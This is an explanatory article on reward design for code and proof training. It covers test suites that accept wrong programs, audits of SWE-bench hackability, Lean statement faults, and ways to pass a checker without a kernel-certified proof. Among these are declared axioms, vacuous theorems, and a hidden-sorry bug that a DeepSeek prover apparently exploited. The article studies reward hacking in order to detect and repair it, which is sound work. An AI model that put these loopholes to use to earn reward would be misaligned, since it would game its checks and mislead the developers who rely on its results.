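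The simplest reward is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. On hard problems, many groups contain no rollout that passes every test, so the policy learns nothing from them. Fractional credit, which rewards the share of tests passed, gives the policy something to learn from in these groups. However, a program that passes 39 of 40 tests then gets 0.975, almost as much as a correct one, and a program that always prints "no" may get about half the full reward on a yes-or-no problem.

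Developers can reduce this problem by keeping partial credit small. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a program earns 1.1 for passing all tests, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share it passes. The program with 39 of 40 passes would earn only 0.0975. Masud, Wasi and colleagues survey more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) and list other ways to supplement sparse test results, such as a learned critic or a bonus for structural similarity to a reference solution. They advise keeping test results as the main reward wherever the code can run.

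GRPO partly cancels the effect of keeping partial credit small. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but seven pass half of the tests and one passes 90 percent. The rewards are 0.05 and 0.09, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the best program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct program would get. This helps if the program is close to a correct solution and harms if it passes most tests by a shortcut. The division may also be why Zhang and colleagues saw little change when they varied the scale of partial credit between 0.05 and 0.20, although removing partial credit clearly lowered the scores.

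Repository tasks need a more elaborate test suite. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, an agent in SWE-bench, the best-known collection of these tasks, receives a real project's code and the description of a GitHub issue, and must produce a *patch*, a set of edits that resolves the issue. Some tests must fail before the patch and pass after it, which shows that the patch changed the faulty behaviour. Others already pass and must continue to pass, which catches patches that break something else. The *gold patch*, the fix the project's maintainers accepted, meets both conditions. The tests usually come from the same contribution as the gold patch, so their author wrote them to confirm that particular fix and had no reason to anticipate every other patch an agent might write.

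### Three tests and a wrong program

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the task's author supplies three tests. Program A removes repeated numbers, sorts the rest and returns the second from the end. Program B does the same but doesn't remove repeats.

| Input | Expected | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
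| 9, 5, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 5, 5 (not in the suite) | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Program B passes all three tests but is wrong whenever the largest number occurs twice, so it is a systematic false positive. If four of eight rollouts contain program A, two contain program B and two crash, programs A and B both get an advantage of +0.58. If all eight contain either program A or program B, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and nothing discourages program B. A fourth test with a repeated maximum would catch the error, but only if the person writing the tests thinks of that case.

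Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with EvalPlus, which added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short Python tasks. They had a language model write initial inputs, guided by reference solutions, and generated many more. In the preprint *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026, not the Zhang quoted above) counts 3.1 tests per task in MBPP and 105.4 in the extended version, MBPP+. When Zhang sampled programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, 15.3 percent of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. However, some of the extra tests are wrong, and EvalPlus's public issue tracker lists several.

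### How often repository tests accept a wrong patch

Real projects have larger test suites than MBPP, but also far more behaviour to test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how many tasks have tests that accept a patch that does not do what the gold patch does. The November 2026 version covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks that OpenAI published in 2024.

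Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests that the patch must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, then asked it to write up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran these patches in each task's own environment. A passing patch could still be a correct fix, so Rajan discarded patches with the same text as the gold patch and had another model write a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counts as *hackable* if some passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch on at least one of these inputs.

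| Attacking model | Tasks with a differing patch | Differing on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first row comes from one run, and the others are averages of three. The tests were the same throughout, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the test suite. The last row is more relevant to training, because a policy has no access to the gold patch.

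A patch that differs from the gold patch can still be correct, because an issue may allow several fixes. The right-hand column is stricter, but it relies on a model's judgment of which inputs the issue states. Rajan read the weaker attacker's passing patches by hand and found clear exploits in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3 percent). Nobody read the stronger attacker's 179 differing patches. All the tasks come from two projects, the web framework Django and the astronomy library Astropy, so the rates may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

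Papers that cite 28.5 percent, including Zhang's, use the June version of Rajan's preprint, which reported 28.6 percent for the same 49 tasks. Three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable turned out to pass only with the gold fix, and removing them lowered the rate to 22.4 percent. It is easy to mistake a correct fix for an exploit. When Rajan withheld the gold patch from the stronger attacker, 31 percent of its supposed exploits were the gold patch itself. Rajan suggests that the shortest way to pass the tests is often the right fix, though the model may also have memorized fixes from this public benchmark.

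An attack shows what a test suite permits, but not how often models exploit it. To find out what suites had rewarded in practice, Rajan examined the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent working on a task), selecting only those whose patches passed the tests. The model was trained by imitation, but the tests served the same function as a reward because they determined which behaviour it would learn.

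Rajan ran 873 of these patches, one per task, alongside the gold fix. Of these, 60.7 percent gave a different result from the gold fix on at least one input, and 19.4 percent did so on an input that the issue describes. A language model reviewed this second group and judged 60 patches wrong, or 6.9 percent of the 873. Most of the others differed in harmless ways, such as the order of the output, and in 15 cases the agent followed the issue more closely than the gold fix did. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong, so the estimate ranges from 6.4 percent if both models must agree to 10.5 percent if either is enough. No person labelled these cases. Rajan also excluded patches identical to the gold fix, about 7 percent of the total, so the share of wrong patches among all rewarded trajectories would be slightly lower.

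The wrong fixes included partial repairs, patches that checked for the tested inputs, and patches that dropped a security check. Similar reviews found that 5.4 percent of the fixes were wrong in the training data of R2E-Gym, another repository collection, and 2.3 percent were wrong in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

Estimates of how often tests accept wrong patches depend heavily on what an auditor counts as wrong. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 accepted patches from leading models were wrong, and calls this rate of 0.9 percent a lower bound. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model verdicts agreed. TestJack, another audit that Rajan discusses, generated new tests for the task's requirements and kept those that the reference solution passed. It rejected 43.5 percent of passing DeepSWE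 attempts. The two audits also examined different models, so the gap doesn't show which method is more accurate.

Rajan also checked whether models do better on hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that the stronger attacker could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for tasks on which the attacker could pass the tests with either a wrong patch or a right one. After Rajan pooled three attacks and compared only tasks that the attacker could pass, hackability still made a modest difference. A high pass rate on suspect tasks is therefore weak evidence that their tests are bad.

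When an agent sends payments or edits records instead of writing code, the checker inspects the state of the application afterwards, and it can miss side effects. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) made small edits to correct runs on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which has browser tasks in business software. Both checkers rejected every run spoiled by an omission or a wrong value, but they were much worse at detecting unrequested changes. AppWorld's tests accepted a duplicated action in all six tasks built from two templates, because they did not count the new records. Adding one count to each template's tests fixed this without rejecting any correct run. Three published training methods use a task set that includes one of these templates, and their formulas would give full reward to a run with the duplicated action.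 WorkArena's form checker, called once after submission, accepted all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. Abrich chose the edits after reading the checkers' code and trained no policy, so these results are not error rates, and it is unknown whether training would reinforce such behaviour.

### Repairing a suite

When an audit finds a wrong patch, the remedy is to add a test that rejects it. Developers increasingly ask a language model to write that test, but the new test can also be wrong. Rajan required each repair test to pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong one. Of the 105 model-written tests that ran to a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected it. Rajan examined six faulty tests and found a plain bug in each, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Adding such a test to a training task would make the reward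 impossible to earn, even with the gold patch.

Having a second model judge the tests did not solve the problem, because its judgments were often wrong. Across four versions of the repair procedure, the judge predicted 92 times that a test would block an exploit. Rajan could settle 61 of these predictions by running the code, and 30 of the 61 were wrong. Some of the tests failed on the gold patch, and others passed on both the gold patch and the exploit. In the version without any check against the gold patch, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

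The failure rate comes from one model's first drafts on a handful of tasks, so it does not show that model-written tests are useless. Rajan later applied the procedure to 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data, including those found in a second, larger search. This time every test had to pass on the gold fix and fail on the wrong one, and 290 of the 324 ended up with such a test. However, each repair removes only a known exploit. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacks still worked on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

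### What permissive tests do to training

Rajan measured test suites and training data but did not train a model. Zhang trained models in an experiment on MBPP, comparing two arms that differed only in their tests. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main question, the number of runs and the criterion for success before the data existed.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on the same 250 tasks in both arms, using GRPO with eight rollouts per group for 400 steps, and ran each arm with five random seeds. In the lenient arm, a program earned the reward by passing the original MBPP tests. In the strict arm, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead. Zhang then evaluated both arms on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, using the extra tests throughout.

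Training reward was 8.37 points higher in the lenient arm, but its score on the held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower (90 percent interval for the loss: −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss of less than 1.5 points as acceptably small, and the interval's upper bound is about half that. The lenient tests therefore made the training reward a poor measure of progress but did little measurable harm to the model.

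The result is less reassuring because training raised held-out scores by only about 2 points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss just under the 1.5-point limit would have cancelled most of this gain, and even a loss of 0.75 points would have cancelled more than a third of it. On the other hand, the strict arm finished only slightly ahead even though the evaluation used the same kind of tests as its training, which should have favoured it.

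Zhang also examined the code behind the extra reward. In the Qwen runs, 2,821 recorded programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang classified all of them under written rules, judging the individual tasks by hand, and found that 47.57 percent were actually wrong, with a 95 percent interval from 36.4 to 60.5. The others failed because of a mistaken extra test, an input the task does not allow, a difference in convention or a resource limit. Under the first version of the rules, the share of wrong programs was 68.84 percent, and it fell as Zhang recognized more of these other causes.

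So the strict tests were also imperfect. Programs that passed only the original tests made up 8.82 percent of the lenient arm's rollouts. (Zhang once calls this a share of the rewarded rollouts, but that share was about 15 percent.) If a little under half of these programs were wrong, real mistakes account for roughly 4 of the 8.37 points. Much of the remaining gap comes from programs that were not wrong but failed the strict tests.

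The policy did not learn to exploit the lenient tests more as training went on. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference within the margin of error. On most of the tasks that persistently rewarded wrong programs, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's accepted programs as among the policy's. On the worst of these tasks, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single exploit. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones.

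One likely reason is that a wrong program such as program B in the earlier example gains an edge only in groups where it is accepted and no correct program appears. In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, but this share did not grow during training. This fits the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues, 2026), which shows that wrong solutions should not take over as long as Youden's J is positive.

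Developers can find weak test suites before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted where the lenient arm would later earn undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks that the check had flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. Repairing 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of these failures, although some of the failures were due to faults in the extra tests. The check requires a stronger test suite, which most training sets lack.

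Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The share of truly wrong programs was 45.4 percent for DeepSeek and 62.8 percent for Llama, though Zhang checked fewer cases for Llama. The average held-out difference stayed small. Undeserved rewards did not grow when training was extended to 800 steps, but only the DeepSeek runs were sensitive enough to make this convincing. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the lenient Qwen arm had finished 1.60 points behind the strict one, but this warning sign did not replicate with DeepSeek, whose lenient arm finished 1.39 points ahead.

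All of these models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained briefly on short exercises, and Zhang limits the claims to this setting. A stronger policy, or one trained for much longer, might find exploits that these models did not.

Other work has reported larger effects. Zhang and colleagues built a test suite called RobustTests and used it to train Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, on about 3,300 competition problems. They had a language model write programs that passed some of the existing tests and failed others, then asked for new tests that would expose the mistakes in these nearly correct programs. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Finally, they grouped tests that caught the same programs and picked tests from each group to cover many kinds of mistake.

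The model scored 65.41 percent on the LiveCodeBench benchmark after training on the old tests and 67.84 percent after training on the new ones. Both sets had about 40 tests per problem, so the gain came from choosing the tests better. Adding partial credit raised the score further, to 68.39 percent. The new tests also raised the score on problems from the competition site Codeforces from 35.56 to 38.47 percent. The paper's tables give one score per configuration, with no spread over repeated runs, so some of the 2.4-point difference on LiveCodeBench could be chance.

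Rajan says that Liu and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in three repository training sets for *Arctic-SWE* and also reported gains from training. Rajan's brief account does not give the size of the gains or how much of them came from the stronger tests. According to Abrich, *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, an anonymous paper submitted to ICLR 2027, found that making half of the training checkers too permissive lowered a model's true capability by 7 points. That paper studied errors planted in artificial environments, while Zhang studied errors already present in a widely used test suite.

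These results can all be true, because the experiments differ in almost every way that might matter. RobustTests used harder problems, on which failing programs are more often nearly correct, and a model more than 20 times the size of Zhang's. The 7-point loss came from a much higher error rate than a suite like MBPP has. Only Zhang's experiment had both a preregistered comparison and several seeds, and it supports the narrow conclusion that a small model can train on ordinary leaky tests for a few hundred steps without much loss. Repeating the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model and competition problems would show whether that conclusion holds more broadly.

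### Tests that reject correct programs

The task in the earlier example does not say what to return for the list 5, 5, which has no second value. If the author adds a test that expects an empty result, the suite will reject a program that reports an error instead, even though the task does not rule this out. Repository tests have the same weakness on a larger scale because they were written to fit the gold patch.

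In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 hard tasks and found, according to Rajan's summary, that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The share among the hard tasks is so high partly because a faulty test makes a task look hard. OpenAI also considered the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems during training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

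OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the faults to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which left some of them too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the full set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent. Some tests required class names to match the maintainers' code exactly, even though the agent had no way to know them. Both percentages include more than false negatives, since a vague task can be unfair even if its tests are sound.

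SWE-bench Verified can be both too strict and too permissive because each task's tests were written to confirm one particular fix. The tests may require an incidental detail of that fix, such as a name, and fail to check behaviour that its author took for granted. In training, when a task's tests reject every correct patch that lacks the detail, all the attempts in a group usually get the same reward, so they provide no learning signal and waste computing time. If the policy happens to guess or remember the required name, the update rewards it for that.

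Adding tests makes a suite less likely to accept a wrong program but more likely to reject a correct one, at least when a program must pass every test to earn the reward. Suppose each test has a 1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a given correct program, independently of the others. The program passes all of the tests 97 percent of the time if there are three, but only 35 percent of the time if there are 105. Real errors are not independent, but one wrong rejection is still enough to deny a correct program the reward.

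Zhang and colleagues' validation program for RobustTests discarded about 30 percent of the generated tests as invalid, but a manual inspection found that about 10 percent of the remaining tests were also invalid. Partial credit reduces the harm from invalid tests, because a correct program that fails one still earns some reward. It raised the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2 points without the validation step and by 0.55 points with it.

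To build their training set, Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 competition problems that came with human submissions labelled correct or incorrect, and generated new tests to catch wrong programs that the old tests had missed. They note that when a submission labelled correct fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable for automatic checking. They therefore risk discarding a correct program if they trust the test, or keeping a wrong one if they trust the label.

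They chose cleaner labels even though this meant losing some correct material. They kept a new test only if the human solutions agreed on its output, and then removed doubtful tests, submissions and whole problems. This left 2,723 problems, or 22 percent. Requiring agreement would remove an unfair test such as the one with 5, 5, because some correct programs return an empty result and others report an error. But it could also remove the useful test with 3, 5, 5, which exposes program B's mistake, if enough of the accepted human submissions share that mistake and their outputs therefore differ from program A's.

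## Checking proofs with Lean

A formal proof that a program is right covers every case, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs somebody chose, and a computer can check each step of the proof. Lean is a programming language and *proof assistant*, software in which people or models write such proofs and have them checked. It lets developers reward proofs, which DeepSeek left out of R1's mathematics data. Srivastava and Aggarwal argue, in an earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi cite, that a policy cannot trick a proof checker. That is nearly true of the small program that checks the steps, but the reward also depends on the statement someone wrote to be proved and on the other software that delivers the proof and reports the result.

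### From a statement to a checked proof

A *formal statement* is a claim written in Lean's language, in which every symbol has an exact definition. In the example below, the first line states that the sum of two even integers is even, and the other lines prove it.

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
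```

The statement introduces two integers, a and b, and assumes that both are even. These assumptions are named `ha` and `hb`. The claim follows the last colon before `:=`. Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics, defines a number as `Even` if it equals some integer added to itself. The two `obtain` lines take these integers, m and n, from the assumptions. The last line gives m + n as the integer for the sum, and `omega` confirms that a + b = (m + n) + (m + n).

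Commands such as `obtain`, `exact` and `omega` are *tactics*. Each builds part of a *proof term*, an expression that spells out the whole argument in a much smaller language. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type "integer". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking its type. The *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core, works out the type of the finished proof term and accepts the term if that type matches the statement.

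Lean can tolerate mistakes in long, complicated tactics because nothing they produce counts until the kernel accepts it. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for a September release, lists a fix for two tactics that sometimes built a proof the kernel rejected. This bug could stop users from proving a true theorem but could not make Lean accept a false one. The kernel checks a language model's proofs in the same way, so nobody has to trust the model or know how it found them. Users can also export a proof and have it checked independently, as Lean's creator, de Moura, points out in *The State of Lean* (2026).

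### One attempt in training

The training software gives the policy a statement with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof belongs, and the policy writes a proof to replace it. The software puts the statement and proof in a file and runs Lean on it, using fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib. Lean carries out the tactics, stopping with an error if one fails, and passes the finished proof term to the kernel. The software then checks that the policy has not altered the statement or left a `sorry` behind, and records the reward. The table shows three possible endings for the proof above.

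| Last line of the attempt | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩` | the kernel accepts the proof | 1 |
| `exact ⟨m - n, by omega⟩` | `omega` fails, because the equation is false | 0 |
| `sorry` | Lean compiles the file with a warning | 0 |

In the last row, software that looked only for errors would give a reward of 1.

Unlike an answer matcher, this checker needs no reference answer. It rewards any valid proof, even one unlike what a person would write, and gives no reward for a correct conclusion if the argument is invalid. For example, the earlier argument about two dice reached the right probability by noting that every third whole number is a multiple of 3. It would fail at the step from whole numbers to dice totals.

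Lean also rejects some attempts that contain the right idea, and a long proof with one small gap gets the same reward as no proof. The policy may get a theorem's name wrong, or its tactics may exceed the time limit. Changes to Lean can also cause rejections, because a model learns from text written for many versions. The September release renamed the widely used `if_pos` to `ite_eq_left`. The old name still works for now, but the release also removed an argument from another function without a grace period.

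### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) therefore places the *trust boundary*, the limit of Lean's guarantee, at the kernel. Everything before and after the kernel's check needs some other form of validation.

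A statement's meaning can easily change in Lean, as subtraction shows. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. A Lean function must return a value of its declared type for every input, and since −1 is not a natural number, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. For similar reasons, it defines 2/0 and √−1 as 0. These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent, but they can surprise anyone who expects ordinary arithmetic. For example, n − 3 + 3 = n holds for every integer n but fails for the natural number 2, because 2 − 3 is 0 and 0 + 3 is 3.

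A problem in the FormalMath benchmark has this defect. It defines M as the set of all numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also 1. The task is to prove that M is a proper subset of N, but the formal version uses natural numbers throughout.

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
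|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean's version, the smallest number in N is 5, so N no longer contains 2, which belongs to M. The relation has reversed, and N is now a proper subset of M. The formal statement is false, so every attempt to prove it gets a reward of 0. Declaring the numbers as integers would fix the statement.

Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides the nth term. The formal version omits the word "positive":

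```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The assumption `ha` now covers n = 0 as well. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies that 0 = 1, and anything follows from a contradiction. The theorem is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true only because no sequence satisfies its assumption. Two lines are enough to prove it:

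```
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The first line applies the assumption to 0, and the second simplifies the result to a contradiction. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, even though it has nothing to do with divisibility. The same two lines would prove that n divides the nth term plus one. If one rollout in a group of eight finds this shortcut and the others fail at the intended problem, that rollout gets the maximum advantage of +2.65.

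An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, also had an error involving zero. One problem describes an infinite repeating word with minimal period N, and the formal version assumed that no number below N is a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period and the assumption can never hold. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

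A formal statement that leaves out part of the original problem can be easier or harder to prove. One formal version of a 1983 olympiad problem requires a proof of the inequality but not the cases in which equality holds, which makes it easier. Leaving out an assumption can make a theorem harder to prove, or false. One CombiBench problem is to prove that the midpoints between 997 points include at least 1,991 different ones. Its first version was false because it did not require the points to be distinct, and 997 copies of one point have only one midpoint.

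A missing assumption can also be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' first example is a linear algebra exercise whose formal version omits the textbook's condition that the space V be finite-dimensional. They call this condition essential, but the result holds in any dimension, because every subspace has a complement under the axiom of choice, which Mathlib accepts. The formal version is therefore a true and more general theorem. Deciding whether a difference from the textbook matters takes mathematical judgment, and specialists can get it wrong.

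### Auditing five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to find such defects on a large scale. These programs search Lean statements for risky patterns, such as a division or a subtraction of natural numbers. They then try to prove that the risk cannot arise, for example because an assumption keeps the divisor away from zero, and report a *finding* if the proof attempt fails. Other checkers look for specific values that disprove the theorem, contradictory assumptions, and statements that rely on unproved claims.

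The checkers produced 4,833 findings on 13 released versions of five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench). Of these findings, 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample.

Neither number is an error rate, and dividing 4,833 by the 10,318 statements checked does not give the share that are faulty. One statement can produce several findings, and the same problem can count several times because seven of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of miniF2F. Many findings are also false alarms. A language model reviewed the findings from ProverBench and removed 35 percent, because a condition the checker had not recognized ruled out the risk.

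The certified findings are more reliable but unevenly distributed. ProverBench has 325 problems but accounts for 208 of the 398 certified findings, apparently because the checkers found 199 uses of an axiom or a `sorry` there. FormalMath has 141 for 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5 percent of its statements have a defect of this kind. The share of unfaithful statements could be higher, because pattern checkers cannot detect that half of a question is missing.

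Language models can look for missing content, but they report too many false errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 92 problems whose errors were known from community reports and corrected versions. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its reports were correct. Both models were much better at spotting missing content than at noticing that a translation had changed the mathematics. They can help human reviewers decide where to look but cannot replace them.

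Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the defects had lowered their scores. ProofNet's original statements are often too weak, and provers scored lower on ProofNet#, a human-corrected version. The 20-statement test is too small and selective to show how much unprovable statements lower scores on a whole benchmark. But the two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark's total score can look plausible even when its statements are faulty.

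Scores also depend on which version of a benchmark a developer uses, and papers often don't specify the version. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs* reports that the French company Mistral claims 100 percent on miniF2F for its open prover. A prover can reach that score without cheating only if every statement in the benchmark is provable. The audit's checkers reported five counterexamples in an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F, so a perfect score on that version would have been a sign of cheating.

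### Where provers get their statements

Training takes far more statements than people can write, so developers rely on *autoformalization*, in which a language model translates informal problems into Lean. For AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, a model turned about a million problems into tens of millions of formal statements, including many variants of the same problem. Nobody could compare that many statements with their originals, so AlphaProof instead tried to prove or disprove each one. The kernel can check a disproof as reliably as a proof, because a disproof is a proof of the statement's negation.

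This makes many unfaithful statements useful for practice. The kernel still checks proofs correctly when a problem has been mistranslated. A policy that is allowed to disprove statements as well as prove them could earn a reward on the faulty FormalMath problem by showing that 2 belongs to M but not to N. An accepted proof of a mistranslated statement is a false positive if the developer wants to reward solving the original problem, but not if the aim is to reward skill at formal proof.

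A vacuous statement is true, so trying to disprove it will not expose the problem. A developer can instead ask a prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. DeepSeek did this in 2024 for the first DeepSeek-Prover, which was trained partly on machine-translated competition problems. DeepSeek also had a language model grade the translations. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025, a general model broke hard theorems into intermediate claims, each of which became an additional training problem. These claims are written in Lean from the start, so translation from English cannot distort them, but any flaw in the original theorem carries over.

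A faithful translation matters more when someone wants to claim that a model has solved a particular problem. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof attempted them. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that autoformalizes a model's answers and then tries to prove them. Its precision is 84.5 percent, so about 15 in every 100 answers it accepts are wrong.

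A suspiciously easy proof is sometimes a sign that the formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A long proof doesn't guarantee that the statement is right. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with de Moura, describes the proof as logically flawless but adds that mathematicians were still debating whether it answers the original question.

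### Getting past the kernel

Even with a faithful statement, the training software can record a success that the kernel never certified. This happened with `apply?`, a tactic that searches Mathlib for a result to complete the proof. It could insert a hidden `sorry`, which normally triggers a warning. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a separate error involving *universe levels*, the labels Lean uses to keep types of different sizes apart, could then stop Lean before the theorem reached the kernel. Lean reported neither a warning nor an error, so software that checked only for these messages counted the theorem as proved.

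Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this failure in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Both PutnamBench proofs make the same odd conversion, from ordinary whole numbers to Lean's type for the sizes of infinite sets, which triggers the universe error. This repetition suggests that the model had learned to make the conversion. The researchers conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are too few to support so broad a claim, especially without evidence of how often training rewarded the conversion. However, `apply?` is an ordinary tactic, so a policy could easily find this loophole by chance.

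Other shortcuts work as Lean's designers intended but require trusting more than the kernel. The tactic `decide` proves a claim, such as that a particular number is prime, by having the kernel compute the answer. `native_decide` is faster because it compiles the computation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result as an axiom, so the proof is only as reliable as the compiler. Lean also lets programmers substitute a faster version of a function without proving that the two versions agree. People have used such substitutions, as well as compiler bugs, to prove `False`, a statement that is never true and from which any theorem follows.

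A policy can also declare what it needs as an axiom. The line `axiom h : P` makes Lean accept P without proof, and a solution can then cite `h`. A policy can cite a benchmark's unsolved problems in the same way, because later proofs can use a theorem that ends in `sorry`. A check that searches only the policy's own text for `sorry` would miss this. Lean's `#print axioms` command catches it by listing every unproved claim a theorem depends on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which displays a statement without letting proofs cite it.

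The Lean community responded to these problems with a tool called comparator. It checks that the submitted theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement, permits only a conservative set of axioms, and disallows `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it does not address the `apply?` bug. Still, a tool that looks for the named theorem in Lean's compiled output should detect if the theorem is missing. Comparator cannot check whether the trusted copy expresses what its author meant.

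### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel is more serious, because the checks described so far rely on the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people found very few such bugs for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. Lean's developers released a fix on July 22.

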